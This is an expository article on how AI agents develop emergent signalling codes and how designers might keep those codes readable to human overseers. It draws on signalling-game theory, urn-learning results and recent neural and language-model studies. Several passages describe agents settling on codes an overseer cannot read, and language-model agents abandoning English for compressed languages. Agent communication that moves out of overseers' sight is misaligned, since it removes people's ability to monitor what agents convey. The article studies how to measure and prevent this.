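# Designing emergent AI communication protocols that humans can interpret

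## How agents come to share a code

Emergent communication is the development of a code by artificial agents that receive reward for working together. The agents' signals start out meaningless, and no programmer assigns them meanings. The signals come to carry information through many rounds of trial and error, because agents that inform each other receive more reward. Researchers have studied this process in mathematical models, neural networks and, more recently, agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A code can work perfectly for the agents even if the people who supervise them can't understand it. Whether designers can steer agents towards codes that people can read depends on how agents develop a code at all.

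### Lewis's signalling game

The first precise account of how agents come to share a code came from philosophy. W. V. Quine had pressed an objection to the common view that words have their meanings by convention. If a convention is an agreement, the first speakers would have needed a language to agree in. His student David Lewis answered the objection in *Convention* (1969) using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose.

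Lewis started from everyday coordination problems. When a telephone call drops, both callers want to reconnect, but they can do so only if one calls back while the other waits. Neither cares much who does which. Once a pattern exists, such as the original caller always calling back, neither gains by breaking it alone. Such a combination of actions is an equilibrium, meaning that no one could have done better by acting differently while the others acted as they did.

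Communication can be a problem of the same kind. In Lewis's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), a sexton in Boston knows whether British troops are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. Paul Revere does not know, but has to decide what warning to give. The sexton hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Any assignment of lantern counts to troop movements works as long as both men use the same one.

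A signalling game is a minimal version of this story. The sender sees the *state* of the world and chooses a *signal*. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an *act*. Both then get the same payoff, which depends on whether the act suits the state.

Robots can take the place of the two men. A scout robot enters a room in a damaged building and finds one of three equally common states: a fire, an injured person, or a clear room. It lights a red, yellow or green lamp. A second robot sees only the lamp and brings an extinguisher, brings a stretcher, or moves on. Both robots earn 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise.

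A rule for the scout assigns a lamp to each state, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules. The second robot likewise has 27 ways to assign acts to lamps. Of the 27 × 27 = 729 pairs of rules, six produce the right act every time. In these pairs, called signalling systems, every state has its own signal and every signal leads to the right act. There are six because fire can have any of the three lamps, the injured person either of the remaining two, and the clear room the last one, which gives 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. *Naturalizing Natural Salience*, by VanDrunen and Herrmann, gives the number of signalling systems as N! when there are N states, N signals and N acts. With ten of each, there are 3,628,800.

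The table lists the six codes. Its last column is based on a hypothetical human bystander who interprets the lamps by analogy with traffic signals and warning signs, taking red to mean fire, yellow to mean the injured person and green to mean clear.

| Code | Fire | Injured person | Clear | Payoff per round | States the bystander gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | yellow | green | 1 | 3 of 3 |
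| 2 | red | green | yellow | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | yellow | red | green | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | green | yellow | red | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | yellow | green | red | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| 6 | green | red | yellow | 1 | 0 of 3 |

All six codes earn the maximum, while a second robot that ignored the lamps and guessed would earn 1/3. Only code 1 matches what the bystander expects, and under code 6 she mistakes a burning room for a safe one. Quine made the same point about traffic lights in his foreword to Lewis, where he noted that red could have meant "go".

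Lewis's full definition of a convention requires more than a code that works. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, a pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone follows it, everyone expects everyone else to follow it, and all have roughly the same preferences about the outcomes. Everyone must also prefer that all follow it if at least all but one do. There must also be an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one did, which makes conventions arbitrary. These conditions must be common knowledge: everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

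*Convention for One* (2026) describes this account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. But Lewis's assumptions are strong. *Communication and Representation* (2020) lists them as common interest, common knowledge and rational choice on both sides. The two robots have a common interest because their designer gave them the same reward, but they may lack common knowledge and rational choice. A weaker definition of convention is enough for machines. Under it, a convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which each party follows because the others do.

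### Two rounds with urns

The philosopher Brian Skyrms examined whether players with no common knowledge and hardly any rationality can find a code, most fully in his book *Signals* (2010). *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) describes his set-up as one in which the sender can only make signs, the receiver can see only those signs, and the two agree on which acts are good in each state of the world.

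Many of these models use a learning rule called Roth–Erev reinforcement, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the reward it has earned so far. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018) write V(i, j) for the accumulated reward from pairing state i with signal j, and start every V at 1. When the scout finds state i, it lights lamp j with probability V(i, j) divided by the sum of V(i, ·) over all lamps. When the second robot sees lamp j, it chooses the act for state i with probability V(i, j) divided by the sum of V(·, j) over all states.

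The rule works like drawing balls from urns. The scout has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one red, one yellow and one green ball. The second robot has one urn for each lamp, and each urn starts with one ball for each act. A robot chooses by drawing a ball at random from the relevant urn. Each robot then puts its ball back and, if the round was a success, adds another of the same kind.

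In the first round the scout finds a fire and draws a green ball from its fire urn. The second robot then draws an extinguisher ball from its green urn. Each draw had a one-in-three chance. The extinguisher is the right act for a fire, so the fire urn now holds two green balls, one red and one yellow, and the green urn holds two extinguisher balls, one for the stretcher and one for moving on.

If the next room is also on fire, the scout lights green with probability 1/2, and the second robot answers green with the extinguisher with probability 1/2, so they succeed through green a quarter of the time. Red and yellow add 1/12 each, which raises the total chance of success in a fire from 33% to 5/12, or 42%. In each of the other two states, the chance falls to 11/36, or 31%, because the second robot is now more likely to answer green with the extinguisher. The average over all three states still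 rises, from 0.333 to 0.343.

Suppose instead that the second round brings an injured person. The scout draws red from an untouched urn, the second robot draws the stretcher from an untouched red urn, and each adds a ball. Two lucky draws have now made the pair more likely to use green for fire and red for the injured person. That is code 6, which the bystander gets wrong in every state. Later draws may reverse this tendency by chance, but a human's misreading of the lamps won't, because it has no effect on which balls the robots add.

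For two states and two signals, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that the share of successful rounds approaches 100% with probability 1, and that each of the two possible codes wins with probability 1/2. The odds are even because swapping the colours doesn't change the rules. By the same symmetry, the six codes for three lamps are equally likely, so a designer who leaves the choice to the urns gets the readable code at most one time in six. The chance may be lower, because Hu and colleagues proved that with more than two states, learning can also settle on a flawed code in which one signal stands for several states (pooling).

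### The same game with neural networks

Researchers began to play such games with deep neural networks in 2016 and 2017. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Mortensen, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. The sender network takes in a list of numbers that represents an object and produces a message, which is a sequence of symbols from a fixed set. The receiver network takes in the message and several candidate objects, then picks the one it predicts is correct. Both networks receive a reward that depends on the pick, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts their weights to make reward more likely. The messages mean nothing at first, but even very simple networks can learn to use them as a shared code. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, cites a 2017 experiment by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues in which two plain feed-forward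 networks learned a protocol for referring to images.

Lamps are a discrete channel because the scout can only light red or yellow. Agents can also communicate through a continuous channel, using a string of arbitrary decimal numbers. In their survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), Lazaridou and Marco Baroni explain that a continuous channel lets training use the receiver's errors to correct the sender's weights directly. A discrete choice prevents this, so training needs a workaround. One is REINFORCE, which treats the signal as an action and raises the probability of signals that were followed by reward, much as a success adds a ball to an urn. Another, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the discrete choice with a smooth approximation during training. Lazaridou and Baroni also see a benefit in discrete symbols. Because human language is discrete too, such symbols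 offer a way to connect the agents' code to it.

The two networks usually learn only from games with each other. Self-play tests them with the partner they trained with, and cross-play tests them with a partner from a separate training run. If two pairs of robots train separately and each pair settles at random on one of the six lamp codes, each pair scores 100% in self-play. If the pairs then swap receivers, the expected score is 1/3, no better than guessing, because two random assignments of three lamps to three states agree on one state on average. The bystander's column in the table also averages one state in three, because she is in the same position as a swapped receiver.

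### Agents that begin with human words

Language models start with words and their ordinary uses, learned from human text, rather than with meaningless signals. Mortensen's definition of emergent communication excludes behaviour that simply results from such training, but several groups have since put language-model agents into games of this kind, either letting them use the words they already know or preventing them from doing so.

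In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had agents communicate without words. The sender had to identify one of eight objects, which differed in colour, shape and size, using a short string of letters that had no meaning at the start. The receiver chose among four candidates. The models' weights stayed fixed for all 200 rounds, so the agents adapted only by rereading a record of the last 20 rounds and, in some versions, their own notes. The most reliable pairs, which had a private notebook and 25 possible messages, chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. These agents had help that players in the urn model lack, because the objects came with English descriptions and the prompt told both agents to build a consistent code. Hu and colleagues remark that players in the urn model need not even be aware that they are in a communication game.

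*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) pairs a field observer, who sees the symptoms of a fictional alien patient, with a remote specialist, who has the list of treatments. Every character they exchange uses up time. With a budget of 2,000 characters a round, the agents kept writing English. Three commercial models changed their language when they had a budget of 150 characters and a separate channel for discussing past rounds. The average perplexity of their messages rose to about 1,700, from about 320 in runs with the large budget and no discussion. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model of English, here the older model GPT-2.

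Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call the resulting languages incomprehensible to humans. The messages' high perplexity is good evidence that they no longer resemble English, but weaker evidence that a person who watched the rounds could not learn them. Replacement agents learned the languages by seeing messages alongside actions, without access to the discussions.

Networks that start without a language can end up with an unreadable code because many codes earn the same reward and most of them are unreadable. Agents that start with English already have a readable code, but they abandon it when a shorter one earns a higher reward.

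### The overseer outside the game

If the bystander is made responsible for the robots, she becomes an overseer, who must tell from the lamps what the robots convey to each other but is not a player in the signalling game. The payoff in that game depends only on the state and the act, not on the lamp's colour or her interpretation of it, so task success is the same whether she understands everything or nothing. The robots therefore have no reason to care whether she can read their code, whereas the sexton and Revere had a reason to prefer a code that onlookers could not read, since a British officer might see the lanterns.

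With three lamps, the designer could program code 1 directly. Designers let a code emerge for tasks where they can't program one because nobody can list in advance the states that agents will need to tell apart.

The remaining option is to influence the learning. Skyrms, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called the choice of signalling system "a matter of chance, not of salience", where salience means whatever makes one option stand out from others that bring the same reward. But the odds need not be even. Argiento and colleagues note that if the urns start with other contents, the two-state game still ends in one of its two codes, but with a probability other than 1/2. For example, a few extra red balls in the scout's fire urn would give one code a head start. The design question is whether something comparable can make real agents more likely to settle on the code that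 the overseer can read, when other codes would earn them the same reward.

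## What it means for a human to read a code

A designer who tries to make a readable code more likely also needs a way to check whether the agents developed one. A code is readable if a human overseer can correctly tell from it what the agents convey to each other. Readability therefore depends on the overseer as well as the code, so any measure of it should be reported with who the overseer was, what she knew about the code beforehand and which messages she had to read.

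Instead of readability, researchers usually report four properties that are easier to measure, none of which guarantees that a human can read the code. Task success is how often the receiver does the right thing, for whatever reason. Information transfer is the number of bits that the signals carry about the states. Agreement means that the agents attach the same meaning to a signal. Compositional structure means that parts of a message carry parts of its meaning, as "red" and "lamp" do in "red lamp".

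### What the lamps carry and what a person can read

Before the scout robot lights a lamp, the room is equally likely to be in any of three states, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with even odds. Each of the six signalling systems removes all of this uncertainty, so code 1, which the bystander could read, transfers as much information as code 6, which she could not. A label on each lamp would make code 6 readable too.

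But labels can't restore information that a code has lost. Suppose the scout learns a pooling code, with red for both a fire and an injured person, and green for a clear room. If the designer labels the red lamp "fire or injured person" and the green lamp "clear", the overseer reads every signal correctly. The code still carries only (2/3) × log₂(3/2) + (1/3) × log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits. When the second robot sees red, it has to guess between the extinguisher and the stretcher, so on average it does the right thing in two rooms out of three.

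A code can also keep all the information and still be unreadable to humans. Suppose the scout sends a sequence of 20 flashes, each red, yellow or green, which allows 3²⁰ sequences, about 3.5 billion. The two networks divide them among the three states by a rule that nobody can state briefly, and the scout picks a different sequence for almost every fire. Each sequence still belongs to exactly one state, so the code carries the full 1.585 bits and the robots never fail. The overseer can't keep a list of meanings, because she will hardly ever see the same sequence twice. She could run a copy of the second robot's network on each sequence, but then she has to trust a machine to do the reading.

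Task success can be high even when the signals carry no information. If 98 rooms in 100 are on fire, a second robot that ignores the lamps and always brings the extinguisher is right 98% of the time.

Compositional structure is closer to what the overseer needs. Suppose the scout has two lamps and must report which of three states the room is in and which of three floors it is on, for a total of nine possible messages. If the first lamp always gives the state and the second always gives the floor, the overseer has six meanings to learn and can read a pair of colours she has never seen together. If the robots assign the nine pairs arbitrarily, she has to memorise all nine. But structure only helps if she can recognise what the parts stand for, and networks may well build their messages from image features that people have no words for.

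### Signalling and listening

It is easy to see whether the second robot uses the lamp signals. This is harder to see in richer environments, where agents have other sources of information and can do well without communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, split the question of whether agents communicate into two parts. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows *positive listening* if some message from another agent changes its behaviour, compared with a blank message. They found that most measures in use at the time captured signalling, and only one was explicitly aimed at listening.

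Their experiment showed that a measure of signalling can be badly misleading. Two neural networks played a game in which each chose an action, and each had a table giving its payoff for every combination of actions. The researchers drew new payoffs at random for every round and showed both tables to both agents. Before acting, the agents could send each other one of a few symbols. The researchers measured signalling with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In the game with two actions each, speaker consistency was 0.202, well above the level for random messages, so one agent appeared to be announcing its next move.

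The researchers then trained agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before it arrived. Speaker consistency was 0.198, practically the same as before, although these messages could not have helped anyone. This happened because each agent chose its action and its message from the same internal layer. Training had sorted that layer by intended action, so the message tracked the action as a by-product. When the researchers gave actions and messages separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

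Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure of listening called the causal influence of communication. For each game, they feed the receiver every possible message in turn and calculate how much its choice of action changes. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of games with two actions and in 99.9% of games with eight. An overseer who studied these agents could have learned to predict a sender's next move from its messages, but would have been wrong to infer that the sender was communicating with its partner.

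Measures of listening have their own faults. The definition requires only that one message somewhere make a difference, which *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls "a relatively weak demand" before proposing stricter versions. Cutting the channel to see whether performance drops can also mislead, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Lowe and colleagues warn that a sudden run of blanks may make them fail even if the messages contained nothing useful. The older measure, which correlates one agent's messages with the other's actions across many games, can miss real listening. If the best reply to "I will take action 1" depends on the payoffs of the round, a receiver that always uses the message well may still take each action equally often after hearing it, and the measure is then zero.

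Causal influence avoids that last problem, but a high value is not enough to show communication. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* treats it as both necessary and sufficient. If the scout lit its lamps at random and the second robot kept choosing its acts by their colour, the lamps would have a large causal influence but carry no information about the room. Lowe and colleagues also list causal influence as insufficient evidence of positive signalling. Communication needs both positive signalling and positive listening, and even together they establish only that something passes between the agents, not what it is or whether a person could tell.

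### Agents that succeed by misunderstanding each other

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) tested whether two agents that signal, listen and always act correctly must mean the same thing by their signals. They used simple simulated agents that could play either role in a signalling game. The game had two states, red and green, and two acts, opening a switch and closing it. In each state, one act earned a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1, and the agents did not know which act would be rewarded.

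The two agents also sat in separate environments. As usual, the receiver never saw the state, but here the sender never saw the act either. The signal and the reward were the only things both agents knew. Each agent learned from past rewards, much as in the urn model, and recorded them by state when it had sent the signal and by act when it had received it. The researchers meant the separation to represent, in extreme form, partners that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines.

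Averaged over 1,000 repeats of the experiment, the pairs earned the maximum reward after 10,000 rounds and used 2.03 signals, almost the minimum of two. But their score for shared interpretation averaged 0.48 out of 1. In just 49% of rounds, the sender itself would have chosen the act that its signal produced.

Suppose the right act is to open the switch in the red state and close it in the green one. Agent A sends signal *x* for red, and agent B has learned to open the switch when it receives *x*. But B sends *x* for green, and A has learned to close the switch when it receives *x*. Every round succeeds, even though *x* signals red when A sends it and green when B does. Neither agent can discover the mismatch, because neither sees the other's half of the exchange. An overseer who learned the code from A's messages would misread every message from B.

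The mismatch became apparent when a third agent joined the pairs, because average reward then reached only 0.80 even after another 10,000 rounds of learning. Groups of three that all played with one another from the start reached a reward of 0.99 and a shared-interpretation score of 0.98. Training in threes produces a shared code because whenever agent C sends *x*, both A and B have to respond with the same act, so they must read *x* alike. The same holds for each of the other pairs, and agents that read a signal alike can only communicate successfully if they also send it alike. When the researchers kept two of the three agents from playing with each other, the pressure to share a code disappeared. Reward still reached 0.99, but the sender's intention matched the receiver's act only half the time.

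Kondylidis and colleagues found the same pattern with unequal payoffs and with three states and acts. The problem can't arise between the scout and the second robot as long as one only sends and the other only receives, because messages then travel in only one direction. The study also looked at agreement among agents and involved no humans. Three agents could agree perfectly on code 6 even if no human could interpret it.

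### Decoding a code after training

If training has not produced a readable code, researchers can try to work out afterwards what the messages mean. They often use a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict something about the agents' situation from their messages. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), a probe used an agent's emergent symbols to identify which of four situations it was in. The probe was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 100% when it was applied to a code that people had designed in advance. The gap between the two codes is evidence that the emergent code did not follow the human categories. It is weaker evidence that the code was inherently hard to interpret, because the agents may have been conveying distinctions that did not match the four situations.

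The direction of the prediction also matters, because reading means inferring the state from the message. *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (2021) used classifiers on two kinds of message between agents that had to reach a goal object. For one kind, the classifiers predicted properties of the goal from the message, and for the other, they predicted the symbol from the object's category. Only the first corresponds to reading. With the pooled lamps, someone who knows that the room is on fire can predict a red lamp with certainty, but someone who sees a red lamp has only an even chance of naming the state.

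A probe also does not produce a rule that a person could learn. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) try to extract such rules in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*. Their algorithm groups the agents' messages by the value of an attribute of the images they describe, such as the shape of an object. Within each group, it finds the positions where the symbol never changes. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same in every message across all groups, and reports the remaining patterns with their corresponding attribute values.

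The researchers applied the method to populations of ten senders and ten receivers. One set of images showed two simple shapes in one of four spatial relations. For these images, a sender's messages had ten symbols, seven of which never varied. The algorithm matched patterns in the other three to particular shapes, including one pattern for two filled shapes of different kinds. It found no pattern for the spatial relation. This fits the agents' poor results, in which receivers picked the right image only 24% of the time in that version of the experiment and 36% in the best one.

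Receivers were correct about 95% of the time on photographs of people, animals and round objects. The algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules for each sender, but the messages had almost no compositional structure as measured by topographic similarity. This is the correlation between how much two images differ and how much the messages about them differ, and it was close to zero. One sender used a string of symbols for skateboarding, no part of which meant anything by itself.

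Vanderplaetse and colleagues had to list the attributes before the algorithm could look for them, so it can't find a meaning that nobody thought of. This limit matters for neural networks, which can succeed at an image game even when the images are pure noise. The results also give the number of rules but not how often a person applying them to a new message would pick the right image, so twenty rules might cover most of what a sender conveys or very little of it.

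### Translation into English

Full sentences would take an overseer less work to understand than a list of patterns. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated agents' messages into English with a technique used for human languages when no translated texts exist to learn from. The agents first played a game in which the receiver had to find the sender's photograph among ten, using a message of six symbols from a set of 64. The researchers then gave the translation system a collection of these messages and a separate collection of English image captions, without indicating which caption belonged with which message. The system started as a language model trained on English, was adapted to the agents' messages, and then improved by translating back and forth between the messages and English.

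The researchers ran four versions of the game, which differed in the nine wrong images. These could be random, show the same kind of thing as the target, show something from the same broader group, or each come from a different category. Receivers found the right image between 71% and 80% of the time. The researchers scored each translation by comparing it with five human captions for the image and keeping the best match. On BLEU, which measures overlapping runs of words on a scale of 0 to 100, the translations scored from 6.08 for the broader-group game to 9.21 for the game with different categories. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.071. The same method scored 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions, though it had fewer of those to learn from.

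These scores show that the system extracted something from the messages, but not that the English was faithful to them. The best set of translations scored 0.19 on CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. Translations of random messages scored 0.15 and real captions 0.29, so the best translations were less than a third of the way from random to real. They tended to get the main subject right and then add details that were not in the picture, such as a computer mouse. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the system having learned from captions that were all of similar length. For an overseer, such errors are worse than gibberish because she can't tell from a fluent sentence where the invented details begin.

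Levy and colleagues also compared codes that had developed in different games or from different random starting points. They translated each code's messages about the same test images and scored every translation. The scores did not correlate across codes, so an image whose message translated well in one code was no more likely to translate well in another. The researchers take this as a sign that every training run produces its own protocol, though an unstable translation system could also produce this pattern. In either case, a good translation of one code is no evidence that the next can be translated equally well, and an overseer whose agents are retrained would need a new translator and a new check on it.

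The scoring can also give a faithful translation a poor score, because a caption describes what a person noticed in a photograph, while the message may convey the camera angle or the colour of the background. As a better check, Levy and colleagues suggest that future work translate a message into English and back into the agents' code, then test how much of the original detail the receiver can still recover.

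### People in the team

In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) had people take part in the game instead of using captions or classifiers as substitutes for human readers. In their first experiment, a parent had to find a lost child on a grid, and the child could help by sending one token. Trained agents had learned to use nine tokens for nine patches of the grid. Each token was a point in a space of numbers, called a prototype, a method that Mycal Tucker and colleagues had introduced in 2021. Prototypes that were close together tended to stand for nearby places. For comparison, another set of agents used one-hot tokens, which are all equally far apart, so the distances between them don't show how their meanings relate.

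The researchers recruited 106 people online and kept 76 after removing incomplete sessions and failed attention checks. Each person played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with a trained agent as the partner. The tokens appeared without explanation as numbered buttons on a flat map. In the one-hot condition, the buttons had the same layout, but the researchers shuffled their meanings. Parents needed an average of 12.74 steps with prototypes and 13.64 with one-hot tokens, out of a maximum of 20.

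Karten and colleagues conclude that prototypes are interpretable to humans, but the benefit they measured depended on the person's role. When the human was the child and chose which token to send, prototypes cut the search from 14.54 steps to 13.09. When the human was the parent and had to interpret the token, as an overseer would, prototypes brought no significant improvement. With 76 participants, a small benefit could have gone undetected, and the researchers suggest that human parents did reasonably well under either code because they kept exploring when a message didn't help. People responded faster with practice in both roles, though the researchers did not directly observe any improvement in team performance over the rounds.

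Their second experiment put each participant in a car that had to cross a junction without seeing the other cars. An intermediary program, the "ghost", decoded the agents' messages and put warning triangles on the screen where other cars might be. Of the 142 people who signed up, the researchers dropped 16 for incomplete sessions. Participants got across in 74.6% of trials when the agents sent messages all the time, 80.1% when they sent them half the time and 79.1% when they sent them 30% of the time. A human reader may therefore do better with fewer messages, even if the omitted ones are accurate. But the participants read the triangles, not the agents' code, so the result doesn't show whether they could have understood the code without the ghost.

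### Reading new messages

The strictest test of readability is to show a person messages she has not seen before and ask her to predict the state that prompted each one or the action that will follow. She may first study a phrasebook or a fixed number of examples. During the test she sees only the message, because seeing the agents' surroundings would let her guess the answer without understanding the message.

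She has to be tested on new messages, because familiar ones test only her memory. With three single lamps there are no new messages left to show her, but with pairs of lamps there are. The researcher can teach her six of the nine pairs, chosen so that she sees every colour in both positions, and test her on the other three. If the code is compositional and she has understood it, she will get them right. She also needs separate questions about states and acts, since she may know that red means fire without knowing that the second robot ignores red.

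We can interpret her score only by comparing it with what she would get by always naming the most common state and with what the best possible reader could get from the same messages. With the pooled lamps, nobody can correctly name the state in more than two rooms out of three, so 67% would be the highest score she could get.

Researchers rarely run anything like this. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey that draws on 181 papers, cites an earlier review by Nicolo' Brandizzi and Luca Iocchi, which found that work with humans in the loop was underrepresented. Karten and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of how well human teammates understand agents' own codes and how this affects the team. Even in that study, the researchers counted the steps taken by the people who received tokens and never required them to say where they thought the child was.

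## When one signal stands for several states

The two robots earn less reward when they use the red lamp for both a fire and an injured person, and they usually learn to stop doing so. But a pooling code like this can be an equilibrium, in which neither robot gains by changing alone, and trial and error can then leave the pair stuck with it. Pooling often goes by other names. *Ambiguity is Kinda Good Sometimes* (2015) calls a strategy ambiguous if it uses one signal for several states, and Hu and colleagues call such a signal an informational bottleneck.

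### Why neither robot changes alone

In total pooling, the signals carry no information, so an overseer learns nothing from them. The scout lights red in every room, or picks a lamp at random, and the second robot always brings the extinguisher. They succeed in one room out of three. Neither robot can improve on this by changing its behavior alone, because the second robot ignores the lamps and the lamps don't depend on the room. Economists sometimes distinguish the two versions. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) uses "pooling" for senders that all send the same signal with certainty, and "babbling" when the signals don't depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's acts don't depend on the signals.

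Partial pooling is less wasteful. Suppose the scout lights red for both a fire and an injured person, and sometimes yellow and sometimes green for a clear room. The second robot moves on when it sees yellow or green. When it sees red, it brings the extinguisher with probability *q* and the stretcher otherwise. Their chance of success is

(1/3) × *q* + (1/3) × (1 − *q*) + (1/3) × 1 = 2/3,

whatever the value of *q*.

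The scout cannot do better by switching lamps in any room. Red succeeds with probability *q* in a fire and 1 − *q* with an injured person, while yellow and green always fail in both cases. In a clear room, yellow and green always succeed. The second robot cannot do better by changing its action either. After red, a fire and an injured person are equally likely, so the extinguisher and the stretcher each work half the time.

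To reach a signalling system, the scout would have to start using yellow for an injured person at the same time as the second robot started answering yellow with the stretcher. If only the scout changed, the second robot would see yellow and move on, abandoning every injured person instead of some of them. If only the second robot changed, it would carry a stretcher into every clear room the scout had marked yellow.

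*Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of Skyrms's *Signals*, analyzes an exception in populations where successful strategies spread. If the scout never uses yellow, and the second robot always answers red with the extinguisher, nobody helps the injured person anyway. Both robots can therefore experiment with yellow without losing reward, and they gain as soon as their experiments coincide. But if the scout uses both yellow and green for clear rooms, and the second robot sometimes brings the extinguisher and sometimes the stretcher after red, every experiment lowers their reward, so the code is stable. In simulations of such populations with three equally common states, between 4% and 5% ended in partial pooling and none in total pooling.

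### How often urn learners get stuck

Argiento and colleagues' theorem rules this out in the long run for two equally likely states, but a few pairs take a very long time. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the two-state game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. Three pairs still had a success rate below 80% at the end, although all three eventually approached a signalling system.

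With more than two states there is no such guarantee. Hu and colleagues proved that learning has some chance of ending in any code that meets two conditions. First, the code must use every signal and have a signal for every state. Second, if a signal stands for several states, no other signal may stand for any of them. The pooled lamps meet both conditions, because red is the only lamp for a fire or an injured person, while yellow and green stand only for a clear room. With three lamps and three states, fifteen codes qualify. Six are the signalling systems and nine are pooling codes, since any of the three lamps can be the one that stands for two states, and any of the three states can be the one with two lamps.

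The theorem doesn't give the probability of each pattern, so Barrett's simulations are the best guide. Each run again lasted a million rounds, with all states equally common. The pairs failed to reach a signalling system in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. The failures with three states were all partial pooling, with success rates close to 2/3. With four states, the failed pairs had success rates close to 3/4. Every pair did better than chance.

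The 59.4% failure rate for eight states includes many mild failures. Barrett defines failure as a success rate below 80%, but his breakdown shows that the 59.4% covers all runs below 87.5%, the level a code approaches when it fails to convey one of the eight states. Only 4.6% of runs ended below 75%.

Training beyond 100,000 rounds barely helps. With four states, 32.1% of runs were below 80% after 10,000 rounds, 23.2% after 100,000 and 21.9% after a million. In smaller batches of 100 runs, 17% were below 80% after ten million rounds and 19% after a hundred million.

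One of Barrett's pooled runs, described here in terms of the lamps, shows why. The scout's urn for a clear room held 186,293 green balls and 146,829 yellow ones. Its urn for a fire held 206,214 red balls and its urn for an injured person held 126,805 red balls, with almost no other colours in either. To succeed even once with yellow for an injured person, the scout would have to draw the only yellow ball among 126,808, and the second robot would then have to draw the only stretcher ball among 146,831. The chance of both is about one in 19 billion, and the success would add just one ball to each urn.

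Adding an extra signal makes this kind of failure much rarer. In batches of 200 runs with three states, Barrett found failure rates of 12% with three signals, 1.5% with four and zero with five. The drawback is synonyms, meaning several signals for one state. Synonyms give an overseer more to memorise, but they harm readability far less than a shared signal does because each still has one meaning.

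The learning rule also affects the results. The urns never lose a ball, so the effects of early accidents persist. When Barrett made each failure remove a ball, the share of four-state runs that passed 80% rose from 78.1% to 99.2%. With eight states, however, the same penalty made results worse, and only 18.5% of runs ended in the highest band of success, compared with 40.6% without any penalty and 88.8% when a success added two balls and a failure removed one. Shearer proves in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* that another simple rule, built from a sequence of yes-or-no decisions, always reaches an optimal signalling system when there are as many signals as states, however common or rare each state is. Barrett's percentages therefore don't predict how neural networks will perform, because they learn differently. The percentages also don't apply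 when salience favours one code from the start.

### When some states are rare

Real states are rarely equally common, and this makes pooling more likely. Skyrms gives an example with two states, one of which occurs 90% of the time. Suppose nine rooms in ten are clear and the tenth holds an injured person. A second robot that always moves on is right 90% of the time, whatever the scout does. If the second robot starts to obey the lamps while the scout is still lighting red and green at random, it will be right only 50% of the time. If the scout starts to signal properly while the second robot still ignores the lamps, the second robot will be right 90% of the time, as before.

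When two states are equally common, a robot that ignores the scout's lamps is right only half the time. It does no worse by obeying random lamps, so it can keep obeying them until the scout's signals begin to make sense. With a 90/10 split, a robot can be right 90% of the time by ignoring the lamps and always assuming the common state. Neither robot gains by changing alone, so they abandon every injured person until both change.

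Whether total pooling is stable depends on how unequal the states' probabilities are and how much the agents experiment. Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger, whose analysis Skyrms reports, added random mutation to populations of senders and receivers, at the same small rate in both. Total pooling was then stable only if the more common state had a probability above a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. If receivers mutated twice as often as senders, total pooling was never stable.

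A larger reward can also make up for a state being rare. Skyrms notes that predators may be rare, but it is unwise to ignore them. Suppose helping an injured person in the robots' building earned nine times as much as moving on from a clear room. Always moving on and always bringing the stretcher would then earn the same, as they do when the states are equally common. A much larger reward would lead the second robot to bring the stretcher everywhere, which is total pooling again.

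Barrett tested urn learners with three signals and three states of unequal probability, using 100 runs for each row of the table. The last column gives the number of runs in which the pair did no better than a receiver that ignored the signals and always chose the act for the most common state.

| Probabilities of the states | Signalling system | Partial pooling (success rate) | No better than ignoring the signals (success rate) |
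|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92 | 8 (67%) | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69 | 31 (70%) | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42 | 58 (75%) | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12 | 80 (80%) | 8 (60%) |
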